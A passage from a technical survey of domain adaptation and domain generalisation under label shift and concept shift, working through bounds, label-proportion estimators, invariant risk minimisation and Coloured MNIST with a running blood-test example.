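The proof goes from the source's true labels to the target's by way of the predictions. Within each domain, the distance between the true labels and the predictions is at most the square root of the error. Between domains, the predictions can be no further apart than the features that produced them. Hence

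d(Yₛ, Yₜ) ≤ √Lₛ(f) + d(Zₛ, Zₜ) + √Lₜ(f),

and the bound follows because √a + √b is at most √(2(a + b)).

In the blood-test example, the divergence between proportions of 90:10 and 10:90 is 0.53, so with perfect alignment the two errors must add up to at least 0.27. These figures use base-2 logarithms, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' statement that the divergence lies between 0 and 1. Natural logarithms would give a valid but weaker bound of 0.18.

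A simpler argument gives a much larger lower bound on the total error. With aligned features, the classifier calls the same fraction r of patients ill in both domains. Since 90% of source patients and 10% of target patients are ill, its error is at least |0.9 − r| on the source and |r − 0.1| on the target, and these add up to at least 0.8. Zhao and Gordon proved this version in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) for a problem in algorithmic fairness, where the two domains are groups of people and the classifier has to approve both at the same rate.

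Under label shift, exact alignment gives an even worse result if the encoder treats both domains alike. Let A be the distribution of features among ill patients and B the distribution among healthy ones. The source features follow 0.9A + 0.1B and the target features follow 0.1A + 0.9B. These can be equal only if A = B, in which case the features contain no information about the disease and the two errors add up to 1. Without alignment, the errors at the source threshold of −1.10 add up to 0.56.

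Alignment can fail even when the lower bound is zero. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2, with half of each domain in each class. The positive class is the upper half of the source interval and the lower half of the target interval, so a classifier that labels inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no mistakes. An encoder that shifts both intervals onto 0 to 1 aligns them perfectly, but it also maps each domain's positives onto the other's negatives. Every classifier's source and target error rates then add up to 1.

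Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN, which matches domains much as G2DM does, to transfer between three collections of digit images. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The fall was larger when they removed 70% of the examples of some digits from the source. This agrees with the theory, but they used more powerful networks for the unbalanced runs, so the class proportions were not the only difference.

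The same problem arises in domain generalisation when a method such as G2DM aligns the training domains with each other. If 90% of patients are ill at one training hospital and 10% at another, matching the two hospitals' features removes information about the disease before the model is used at any new hospital.

### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) reply in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that an encoder should align each class separately. Their condition, generalised label shift, requires the features z to have the same class-conditional distribution p(z|y) in both domains. The overall distribution of z can still differ, so the lower bound no longer implies a large error. Ordinary label shift is the special case where z is the raw input x. The generalised version can also hold when the two domains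 share no raw inputs, for example if digits from two collections look different but an encoder reduces both to similar outlines.

Under this condition, a classifier has the same error rate within each class in both domains, and each domain's overall error is a weighted average of these rates. The sum of the two overall errors is therefore at most twice the highest class error. (Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this highest error the balanced error rate, but the term more often means the average of the class errors.) For the threshold of −1.10, this upper limit is 1.08, which is useless. For a threshold of 0, it is 0.32, which is exactly the sum of the two errors.

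Target labels are missing in domain adaptation, so nobody can align the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight the source examples by pₜ(y)/pₛ(y) and align the weighted source features with the target's. In the blood-test example, the weighted source matches the target before any training. Matching is necessary for generalised label shift but not sufficient. In the counterexample with two intervals, both classes have weight 1 and the features match perfectly, yet the classes have changed places. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that matching is sufficient if the features fall into separate regions, each containing the same single class in both domains. Checking this in the target domain would take target labels.

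### Estimating the new proportions

Once the target's class proportions are known, correcting the classifier takes one line of arithmetic. Lipton and colleagues estimate them with a method called Black Box Shift Estimation. Under label shift, a classifier that flags 54% of healthy patients in the source domain also flags 54% of them in the target. Its predictions ŷ therefore satisfy

pₜ(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ pₛ(ŷ = i | y = j) pₜ(y = j).

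The conditional probabilities form the confusion matrix, which a developer can measure on held-out source data. The developer can estimate the left side using only predictions on unlabelled target inputs. This gives a system of linear equations for pₜ(y), which has a unique solution if the matrix is invertible. Every class in the target must also occur in the source.

In the example, the source classifier calls 58.4% of target patients ill. If q is the true proportion, then

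0.982q + 0.539(1 − q) = 0.584,

so q = 0.10. The threshold formula then gives +1.10, and the error falls from 48.7% to 7.0%. The classifier didn't have to be accurate on the target for this to work. Simply counting its positive predictions would have put the proportion of ill patients at 58%.

With finite samples, solving for q divides any error in the 58.4% by 0.982 − 0.539 = 0.443, which more than doubles it. For 1,000 target patients and 10,000 held-out source patients, the estimate of q has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, much of it because only about 1,000 of the source patients are healthy. This has little effect on the corrected classifier, whose error would still be below 7.5% if the estimate were 5% or 15% instead of 10%.

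Lipton and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is far more conservative. It holds only when the number of labelled source examples, N, exceeds 80 ln(N)/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of joint probabilities pₛ(ŷ, y). Here σ is 0.045, so the guarantee applies only above about 520,000 examples.

The classifier that predicts best on the source may not be the best one for this purpose. The threshold of 0 separates the two classes more evenly and reduces the standard error from 4.8 points to 2.5.

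Later methods use the classifier's probabilities instead of only its yes-or-no predictions. The oldest, which Saerens and co-authors proposed in 2002, starts with a guess at q, uses it to correct each patient's probability of illness, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new guess, and repeats. This expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm searches for the proportions that make the target inputs most likely. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), Garg, Wu and colleagues showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the truth if the probabilities are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. (If probabilities are calibrated, 70% of the source patients given a 70% probability of illness are ill.) They attribute the confusion-matrix method's larger error to the information it discards. In the example, it treats a test result just above the threshold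 the same as one far above it. If the source quantities are known exactly, 1,000 target inputs give a standard error of 3.5 points with the confusion matrix at −1.10 and about 1.5 points with maximum likelihood.

Neural networks are often badly calibrated, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) first adjusts their probabilities using held-out source data. A recent alternative, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026), updates the class proportions after each target sample. Zhang reports that it consistently beats EM on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image collections, across several kinds of calibration and degrees of label shift.

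All these estimators can fail badly if p(x|y) changes. Suppose 90% of patients are ill at both the source and target hospitals, but the target laboratory's readings are all 1.73 lower. The source classifier again labels 58.4% of patients as ill, so the confusion-matrix equation again gives q = 0.10. Moving the threshold to +1.10 to correct for this supposed shift raises the classifier's error rate on these patients from 33% to 87%. Lipton and colleagues' test for label shift checks whether the distribution of predictions has changed. It would detect a change in both cases, but it cannot distinguish an outbreak from a difference in laboratory measurement.

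Using several source domains gives some protection against bad data. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) allows a fraction of the source domains to be arbitrarily corrupted, but the rest must still satisfy the label-shift assumption.

### Before any target data arrive

Like importance weighting by inputs, all these corrections need a sample from the new hospital, so none is available in domain generalisation. A single test result reveals very little about how common the disease is. A developer can collect inputs after deployment and then adjust the threshold, but before that adjustment the source classifier will have made about 487 mistakes on the first 1,000 target patients, compared with 70 for the best threshold. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) studies how to adapt a model after deployment as class proportions keep changing.

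Outside information can replace the sample. For example, if public-health records show that 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, the threshold formula gives +1.10 before the first patient arrives.

Without such information, a developer can choose a classifier that does equally well at any proportion of ill patients. Let a be the error rate among ill patients and b the error rate among healthy ones. In a domain where a fraction π are ill, the risk is πa + (1 − π)b. At a threshold of 0, a and b are both 15.9%, so the risk is 15.9% for every π. No classifier has a lower worst-case risk, because a threshold of 0 is optimal when half of all patients are ill, so every classifier has a risk of at least 15.9% at that proportion.

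| Threshold | Error among the ill | Error among the healthy | Risk with 90% ill | Risk with 10% ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% | 48.7% |
| −0.42 | 7.7% | 28.2% | 9.8% | 26.2% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| +1.10 | 53.9% | 1.8% | 48.7% | 7.0% |

This protection increases the error at some class proportions. In a hospital where 90% of patients are ill, calling everyone ill has an error of 10%, which is lower than the error with the threshold of 0. A developer who knows that between 70% and 90% of patients will be ill can reduce this loss of accuracy by using a threshold of −0.42, which keeps the risk at or below 13.9% over that range.

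Giving the two classes equal total weight in training minimises the average of their error rates, whereas protection against every class proportion requires minimising the larger one. Both lead to the threshold of 0 here only because the example is symmetric. If the healthy patients' results had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the best single threshold under equal weights would be −0.17, with errors of 12.1% among the ill and 4.8% among the healthy. The larger error is lowest at a threshold of −0.33, where both errors are 9.1%.

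ERM can find the threshold of 0 by itself if the training domains are varied enough. In an environment where each hospital has either 90% or 10% ill patients, with equal probability, the pooled data from many hospitals contain about as many ill as healthy patients. With only three hospitals, there is a one-in-four chance that all three have the same proportion of ill patients. The average risk over the environment is then 27.9%, compared with 15.9% at a threshold of 0. If one hospital differs from the other two, the average risk is 16.8%.

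Assuming label shift removes the need for many domains. A classifier has the same two class errors in every domain, so bounding them bounds its risk in every domain. One hospital with enough patients of both classes can supply the data. For the linear class from the earlier examples, with BX = 2 and a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, we can apply the single-distribution bound once to each class. With 10,000 examples of each and 95% confidence in both bounds together, the penalty is about 0.08. Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues needs thousands of domains to reach a penalty that low, because it allows hospitals to differ in any way. However, the label-shift guarantee fails if the new laboratory's readings are 1.73 lower.

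### Tests with real shifts in the inputs

Real outbreaks rarely change only the class proportions. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive tests changed at the same time as treatment, the age of infected people and the virus. They built a benchmark for what they call relaxed label shift, where p(y) changes freely and p(x|y) changes to a limited extent. It covers 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including satellite photographs and tumour scans from different hospitals.

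The domains in these datasets differ in their inputs but have similar class proportions, so Garg and colleagues resampled the target data to produce several degrees of label shift. This gave 560 pairs of source and target. They trained more than 30,000 models with 13 domain adaptation methods and compared them with ERM on the source data alone. Most of the methods beat ERM when the proportions changed little or not at all. Under the most severe label shift, all the popular methods except Noisy Student tended to do worse than ERM.

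Two corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy. The first, applied during training, balances the classes in the source data and in the target data, where it uses the model's own predictions as labels. The second, applied after training, estimates the class proportions in the target data and adjusts the classifier, much as in the blood-test example. Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large label shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

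The benchmark also included two methods by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which align class-weighted features. They improved on the alignment methods they were based on, but under severe label shift they often did worse than ERM. Ordinary methods with the two corrections did much better. No method was best in every case, but on text, ERM trained on the source data with only the post-training adjustment did best overall.

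The adjustment helped even though p(x|y) had changed, which breaks the assumption behind the estimators. The example with the lower readings shows that adjustment doesn't always help in such cases, and Garg and colleagues say that a mathematical account of when it does is still missing. They created label shift by resampling, which may have made the problem easier because it changes how many target examples belong to each class but not what the examples in a class look like. In an epidemic, the two can change together. Every correction in the study used unlabelled target data, so the results apply to domain generalisation only after deployment.

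### Label shift together with other shifts

Theorists have since tried to describe combined shifts more exactly. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts in which the ratio of the target distribution to the source distribution is a product h(x)g(y). This is label shift if h is constant and covariate shift if g is constant. Every other case amounts to one followed by the other, as when an outbreak occurs and a clinic then admits only patients with high test results.

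This family is too broad for unlabelled data to identify. For any positive function g(y), setting

h(x) = pₜ(x) / Σ_y g(y) pₛ(x, y)

reproduces the target's inputs exactly. In the blood-test example, a constant g implies that 57% of target patients are ill, the weights 1/9 and 9 imply 10%, and other choices of g imply other proportions. A developer who allows for both kinds of shift therefore needs some target labels or a further assumption.

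For domain generalisation, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the risk on a held-out domain with a separate term for each kind of change. If s is the mixture of training domains and t the held-out domain,

Lₜ(f) ≤ Lₛ(f) + Σ_c |pₜ(c) − pₛ(c)| Lₛ,c(f) + K Σ_c pₜ(c) W₁(s, t | c).

Lₛ,c(f) is the risk on class c in the training domains, K limits how steeply the loss can change with the features, and W₁(s, t | c) is the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' features within class c. In the blood-test example, the last term is zero. At the threshold of −1.10, the bound is 0.52, close to the true risk of 0.49.

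Yeom and colleagues argue that training on the ordinary classification loss keeps the class-proportion term small, because lowering the overall risk lowers the risk on each class. The example contradicts this. Moving the threshold from 0 to −1.10 lowers the source risk from 15.9% to 7.0% but raises the error among healthy patients from 15.9% to 53.9%, and the bound rises from 0.41 to 0.52. Ordinary training gives little weight to a class that is rare in the training domains, and errors on that class raise the overall risk when it becomes common.

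They then replace the Wasserstein distances with the sum of the feature space's diameter and a loss that a network can minimise. But no Wasserstein distance of this kind can exceed the diameter, so the inequality would hold even if the loss were unrelated to the distance. They report state-of-the-art accuracy for the resulting method on standard benchmarks and on sets of domains with many rare classes, but the bound doesn't explain these results.

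*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) addresses the same combination, using rare blood cells that are scarce in some hospitals' samples as its example. Its method pushes the classes apart and encourages p(y|x) to be the same across domains. This is a sensible goal where each input clearly belongs to one class, but not where classes overlap. In the blood-test example, a patient with x = 0 has a 90% chance of being ill in one hospital and a 10% chance in the other, so a classifier that gives x = 0 the same probability in both hospitals cannot be calibrated in both.

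## What happens when the relation between inputs and labels changes

Under label shift, each class looks the same in every domain, so a developer who learns the new class proportions can correct the classifier. That correction fails when a cue that accompanies one class in the training domains accompanies the other class in a new domain. The standard example is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They put the handwritten digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label at a rate that depended on the domain.

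A coloured image contains exactly the same information as the plain digit together with its colour, as *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) points out. The arithmetic is easier if we also reduce the digit to one bit, low or high. Shape then matches the label in 75% of examples in every domain. Colour matches it in 80% of examples in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the shape indicates the correct class:

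| Domain | Colour matches the label | Shape is right, if colour agrees with it | Shape is right, if colour disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training domain | 80% | 92% | 43% |
| Second training domain | 90% | 96% | 25% |
| Test domain | 10% | 25% | 96% |

The class proportions stay the same, but p(y|x) and p(x|y) both change, so this is concept shift rather than covariate shift or label shift. In both training domains, colour is more likely to be right when the two cues conflict, so predicting from colour alone is the most accurate rule based on these two features.

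### A valid bound for a classifier that fails

Suppose the environment ℰ produces only the two kinds of training domain, each equally often. A developer collects 2,000 domains with 100 examples each and considers four rules: follow the shape, follow the colour, always answer "low" and always answer "high". ERM picks the colour rule, whose training loss is about 0.15. In Theorem 1, Massart's lemma bounds the two complexity terms by 0.007 and 0.074, and with δ = 0.05 the confidence terms add 0.009 and 0.091. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.33 on the error, but the colour rule is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain.

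The theorem is true, but it bounds the average risk over ℰ, and ℰ never produces the test domain. A tighter bound would be more misleading here. The shorter proof by Blanchard and colleagues, with the better constant in Massart's lemma, lowers the certified error to 0.21 but doesn't change the error on the test domain.

Low complexity doesn't protect against a change in the relation between inputs and labels. A class that contains only the colour rule has zero complexity, and Theorem 1 bounds the rule's error at 0.25, yet the rule fails on 90% of the test images. Sampling more domains from ℰ doesn't help much. If reversed domains made up more than 0.15% of ℰ, 2,000 draws would include at least one with a probability of over 95%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that they are rare in ℰ, but the next domain may not come from ℰ.

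The other safeguards that rely on training domains also select colour. Min-max ERM compares the worst training-domain errors, which are 0.20 for colour and 0.25 for shape. Domain-wise validation compares errors on held-out training domains, where colour again has the lower error.

Regularisation can make a predictor rely more on a misleading feature. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where the label is a million times larger than the true cause, and the misleading feature is about a million times larger than the label. A linear predictor that uses the cause needs a weight vector with a norm of one million, but one that uses the misleading feature can have tiny weights. A penalty on large weights therefore pushes the predictor towards the misleading feature. Li and colleagues' advice to regularise more strongly for unseen domains could do harm in such a case.

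### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all training domains. (They call each domain an environment.) IRM trains a representation Φ and a classifier w on top of it:

minimise Σⱼ Lⱼ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Lⱼ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄ in every domain j.

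With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the average label for each value of Φ(x), so the constraint requires that average to be the same in every training domain. Colour fails because the label matches it with probability 0.80 in one domain and 0.90 in the other, while shape passes because the probability is 0.75 in both. A representation that discards all information about the input also passes, but its loss is higher, so IRM selects shape. The zero-one loss would not rule out colour, because the best way to predict the label from colour is the same in both training domains.

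The constraint is hard to enforce when training a network. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty that fixes w at 1 and adds the squared derivative of each domain's risk with respect to w. To see what the penalty does, let the label and both features be +1 or −1, use squared error, and take the predictor a·shape + b·colour. Half the derivative is

a² + b² − a/2 + r·b(a − 1),

where r is 0.6 in the first training domain and 0.8 in the second. It can be zero in both only if b(a − 1) = 0. Setting a = 1 would require b² to be negative, so b must be 0 and a must be 0 or ½. Among these predictors, only the one that follows shape and the one that always outputs zero avoid the penalty. With a single training domain, many predictors that use colour would also avoid it.

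In the original experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times each and reported these average accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75 | 75 |

IRM lost about 17 points on the training domains and gained about 50 on the test domain. Later results were less favourable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried IRM on another coloured version of MNIST, dividing the data into domains in two ways. IRM did no better than ERM with either division, while a model trained on grey images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also tested versions where colour is the stable feature and shape is not, and found that the penalised method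 failed most clearly on these.

### What IRM needs in order to work

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models. It assumes that the d observed inputs are a linear mixture of stable and unstable hidden features, and that a linear map can recover the stable ones. The label must be a linear function of the stable features plus independent noise with mean zero. The guarantee also requires at least d − r + d/r training domains that differ enough from each other, where r is the rank of the representation. Any representation that meets the constraint in training then meets it in every domain the model allows. With 100 inputs and a representation of rank 10, this requires 100 domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call this number pessimistic, because two domains were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

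Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski make the main theoretical case against IRM in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). They assume unlimited examples from each domain, fixed class proportions, and features that are normally distributed within each class. They show that, for linear models, the best solution to IRM's optimisation problem uses only stable features if and only if there are more training domains than unstable features.

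A small example shows what goes wrong with too few domains. The classes are equally common, and all variances are 1. One stable feature has mean +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. Two unstable features have the following means in the positive class and the opposite means in the negative class.

| Domain | First unstable feature | Second unstable feature | Their sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
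| First training domain | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second training domain | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New domain | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each unstable feature changes between the training domains, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both, so it passes IRM's test. A classifier that uses the stable feature and this sum has a training error of about 1%, compared with 16% for the stable feature alone. IRM therefore selects the classifier that uses both, which is wrong 93% of the time in the new domain. Adding a third training domain where both means are 2 would make the sum fail the test, because its mean there would be 4. No other weighted sum of the two unstable features would pass either. But images may have far more unstable features than there are domains available for training.

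For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. In one version with 1,000 unstable features, it differs from the ideal predictor on less than one in 10⁵⁴ training inputs, so no realistic data set would be large enough to show the difference. In a new domain far enough from the training domains, it makes the same prediction as ERM on almost every input. If the relation between the unstable features and the label also reverses strongly enough, its error is at least about 97.5%. When the training domains are varied enough to prevent this, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do about as well as IRM.

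The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but it does not show that ordinary training finds one. Training evidently did not find one in the original Coloured MNIST experiment. The theorem does mean that a low training loss and a small penalty cannot be used as evidence that a network relies on stable features.

The same objections apply to related methods, including one by Krueger and co-authors that penalises the variance of the training risks. In the two-feature example, the colour rule's risks of 0.10 and 0.20 have a variance of only 0.0025, so the penalty's weight must exceed 40 before the shape rule scores better.

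### Where such shifts occur

In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish labels that people assign by looking at the input from labels that come from another source. If people in every domain would label the same photograph the same way, p(y|x) hardly changes. If the label for an X-ray is a biopsy result, p(y|x) can differ between hospitals. On this view, reading digits means predicting an effect (the label) from its cause (the image), the reverse of Schölkopf and colleagues' account.

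*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) similarly argues that changes in p(x) dominate in vision because human labels are consistent, while changes in p(y|x) are common in tables because important variables are missing. For example, suppose people with a certain job and age have an 80% chance of a high income if they live in a city and a 30% chance otherwise. If 90% of them live in cities in one state and 20% in another, their chance of a high income is 75% in the first state and 40% in the second. p(y|x) therefore differs between the states if the table omits city residence, but the covariate-shift assumption holds once that column is added.

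In their 2023 WhyShift benchmark, Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common kind of shift in the tabular data sets they studied. The 2024 study extended this work to 7,650 pairs of source and target regions from three data sets on income, residential mobility and public health coverage. These large samples cover one kind of problem, so they do not show how common such changes are in medical records or images.

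Medical evidence is less direct. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites an earlier study in which several state-of-the-art methods failed to improve predictions of hospital deaths across the hospitals in eICU, an intensive-care database. Changes in p(y|x) could explain the failure, but so could several other kinds of shift.

### Measuring the two kinds of shift separately

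With labelled data from both domains, a developer can estimate concept shift as Chen and Xia define it, the average distance between the label distributions at paired inputs. Their bound is

Lₜ(f) ≤ Lₛ(f) + K_x S_x + K_y S_y.

S_x measures how far the source inputs must be moved to match the target inputs, and S_y is the concept shift. K_x and K_y limit how steeply the loss can change with the input and the label.

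Several pairings of the inputs can minimise the transport objective, so Chen and Xia add a small entropy term to it, which makes the pairing unique. In Coloured MNIST, S_y depends on which pairing is used. The source here is the pooled training domains, where colour matches the label 85% of the time, and the four combinations of shape and colour are the corners of a unit square. Shape and colour agree in 67.5% of source examples and 30% of test examples, so 37.5% of the probability has to move to a neighbouring corner. Changing the shape covers the same distance as changing the colour, but S_y is 0.75 if only shape changes and 0.42 if only colour does. The entropy term divides the moves evenly between the two, which gives an S_y of about 0.58.

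With the absolute error and K_x = K_y = 1, the bound is then 1.11 for the colour rule and 1.21 for the shape rule. Both are vacuous, and they rank the rules in the wrong order. S_x and S_y depend on all the inputs, including those that a model ignores. The result is much better if we measure the shifts on the features that each model uses:

| Features | Source error | S_x | S_y | Bound | True test error |
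| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shape only | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Estimating S_y from data also introduces a bias, because the estimator compares individual labels instead of label distributions. Two examples with the same shape, one from each domain, have different labels with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, even though the rule has not changed. The estimated bound for the shape-only features is therefore about 0.63 instead of 0.25. Chen and Xia prove that this bias disappears when the labels contain no noise, and they bound it otherwise.

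Estimating S_x is difficult in high dimensions, where two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. With N data points and d input coordinates, the error of the usual estimator shrinks like N^(−1/d), so with 70 coordinates, halving the error takes about 10²¹ times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each domain's sample in half and using the distance between the halves to estimate how much of the measured shift is due to sampling.

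They tested the bound on three real tasks. The first was a competition to predict the temperature at which enzymes change state, with about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. They trained a network on the 60 families that were easiest to fit and treated each of the other 120 as a target domain. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and S_y was large. For the other two tasks, Coloured MNIST and PACS, they measured the shifts on the networks' features at regular points during training with ERM, CORAL and MMD, a method similar to CORAL. The bound followed the test error well on Coloured MNIST. On PACS it was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the error.

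Chen and Xia conclude that concept shift caused the failures in the enzyme competition. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the bound, since label noise or differences between the paired inputs can also make S_y large. A more convincing test would compare enzymes from different families with nearly identical inputs.

### Finding out where a network fails

Two networks can have the same test error for different reasons. *Failure Modes* by Galstyan and colleagues, in full *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separates the reasons with four measurements, each of which treats the features and the final classifier as separate parts. Applied to the two-feature example, with two training domains and one test domain, they give the following errors:

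| Measurement | Features keep shape and colour | Features keep only colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained classifier, training domains | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Best classifier for the test domain alone, test domain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best single classifier for all three domains, test domain | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Trained classifier, test domain | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The increase from one row to the next shows where the error arises. In the first network, most of the error appears in the last step. The features would support a classifier that works reasonably well in all three domains, but training produced a different one, so replacing the final layer could solve the problem. In the second network, no final layer can work in all three domains, so the developer has to train new features.

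Galstyan and colleagues applied the method to seven training algorithms. In their version of the coloured-digits benchmark, every domain gives each of three digits its own random colour. Most algorithms made the features of the training domains indistinguishable, but not those of the unseen domains. The error on unseen domains was usually above 80%. The exception was a method that penalises the statistical dependence between features and domains, which had an error of 9% on both the training and the test domains with a suitable penalty.

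The second data set, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. The features were often the main problem, because even the best classifier for the unseen hospital made many errors with them. Galstyan and colleagues then froze the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the final layer. ERM's test error fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, while IRM reached 8.1%. They suggest that training the whole network had damaged the features by making the hospitals look alike. However, the frozen network also had a different architecture and had been trained on far more images, and either difference could explain the improvement.

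Removing the penalty on large weights from the final layer lowered ERM's error further, to 7.0% at the test hospital and from 13.8% to 9.7% at the validation hospital. This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for linear models on fixed features, though it comes from only one data set.

The diagnosis requires labelled examples from domains outside the training set, and Galstyan and colleagues assume that class proportions are the same in every domain. The diagnosis can explain why a model fails on a held-out domain, but the model may fail differently on a domain nobody has seen. On Camelyon17, they found almost no correlation between accuracy at the validation and test hospitals.

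### What the training domains can reveal

A developer can at least check whether p(y|x) varies between the training domains. In the example with 2,000 domains, the developer can count how often each cue matches the label among the 100 examples in each domain. If colour were 85% reliable in every domain, these counts would have a variance of about 12.8. The actual variance is 37.5, so the change is easy to detect. For shape the variance is 18.8, exactly what chance predicts if its reliability is constant. Real images don't come with a list of cues, so the comparison has to use features that a network has learned. It also requires inputs or features that occur in more than one domain.

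The relation between inputs and labels can vary more in a new domain than it did across the training domains. Using one predictor for all the training domains adds only about 0.003 to the squared error here, yet the colour rule fails almost completely in the test domain. A cue that is stable in training can also be unreliable elsewhere. If colour had matched the label in 85% of examples in every training domain, it would have been as stable as shape in training and more accurate, and IRM would have used it too.

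The colour rule has a lower error than the shape rule in any domain where colour matches the label more than 75% of the time. The shape rule's error is 25%, while the colour rule's is 15% in domains like the training domains and 90% in reversed domains like the test domain. If future domains are a mix of these two kinds, colour has the lower average error as long as fewer than about 13% are reversed. The developer can calculate these thresholds but cannot estimate from the training data how likely a reversal is. That estimate has to come from knowing why colour and label were related.
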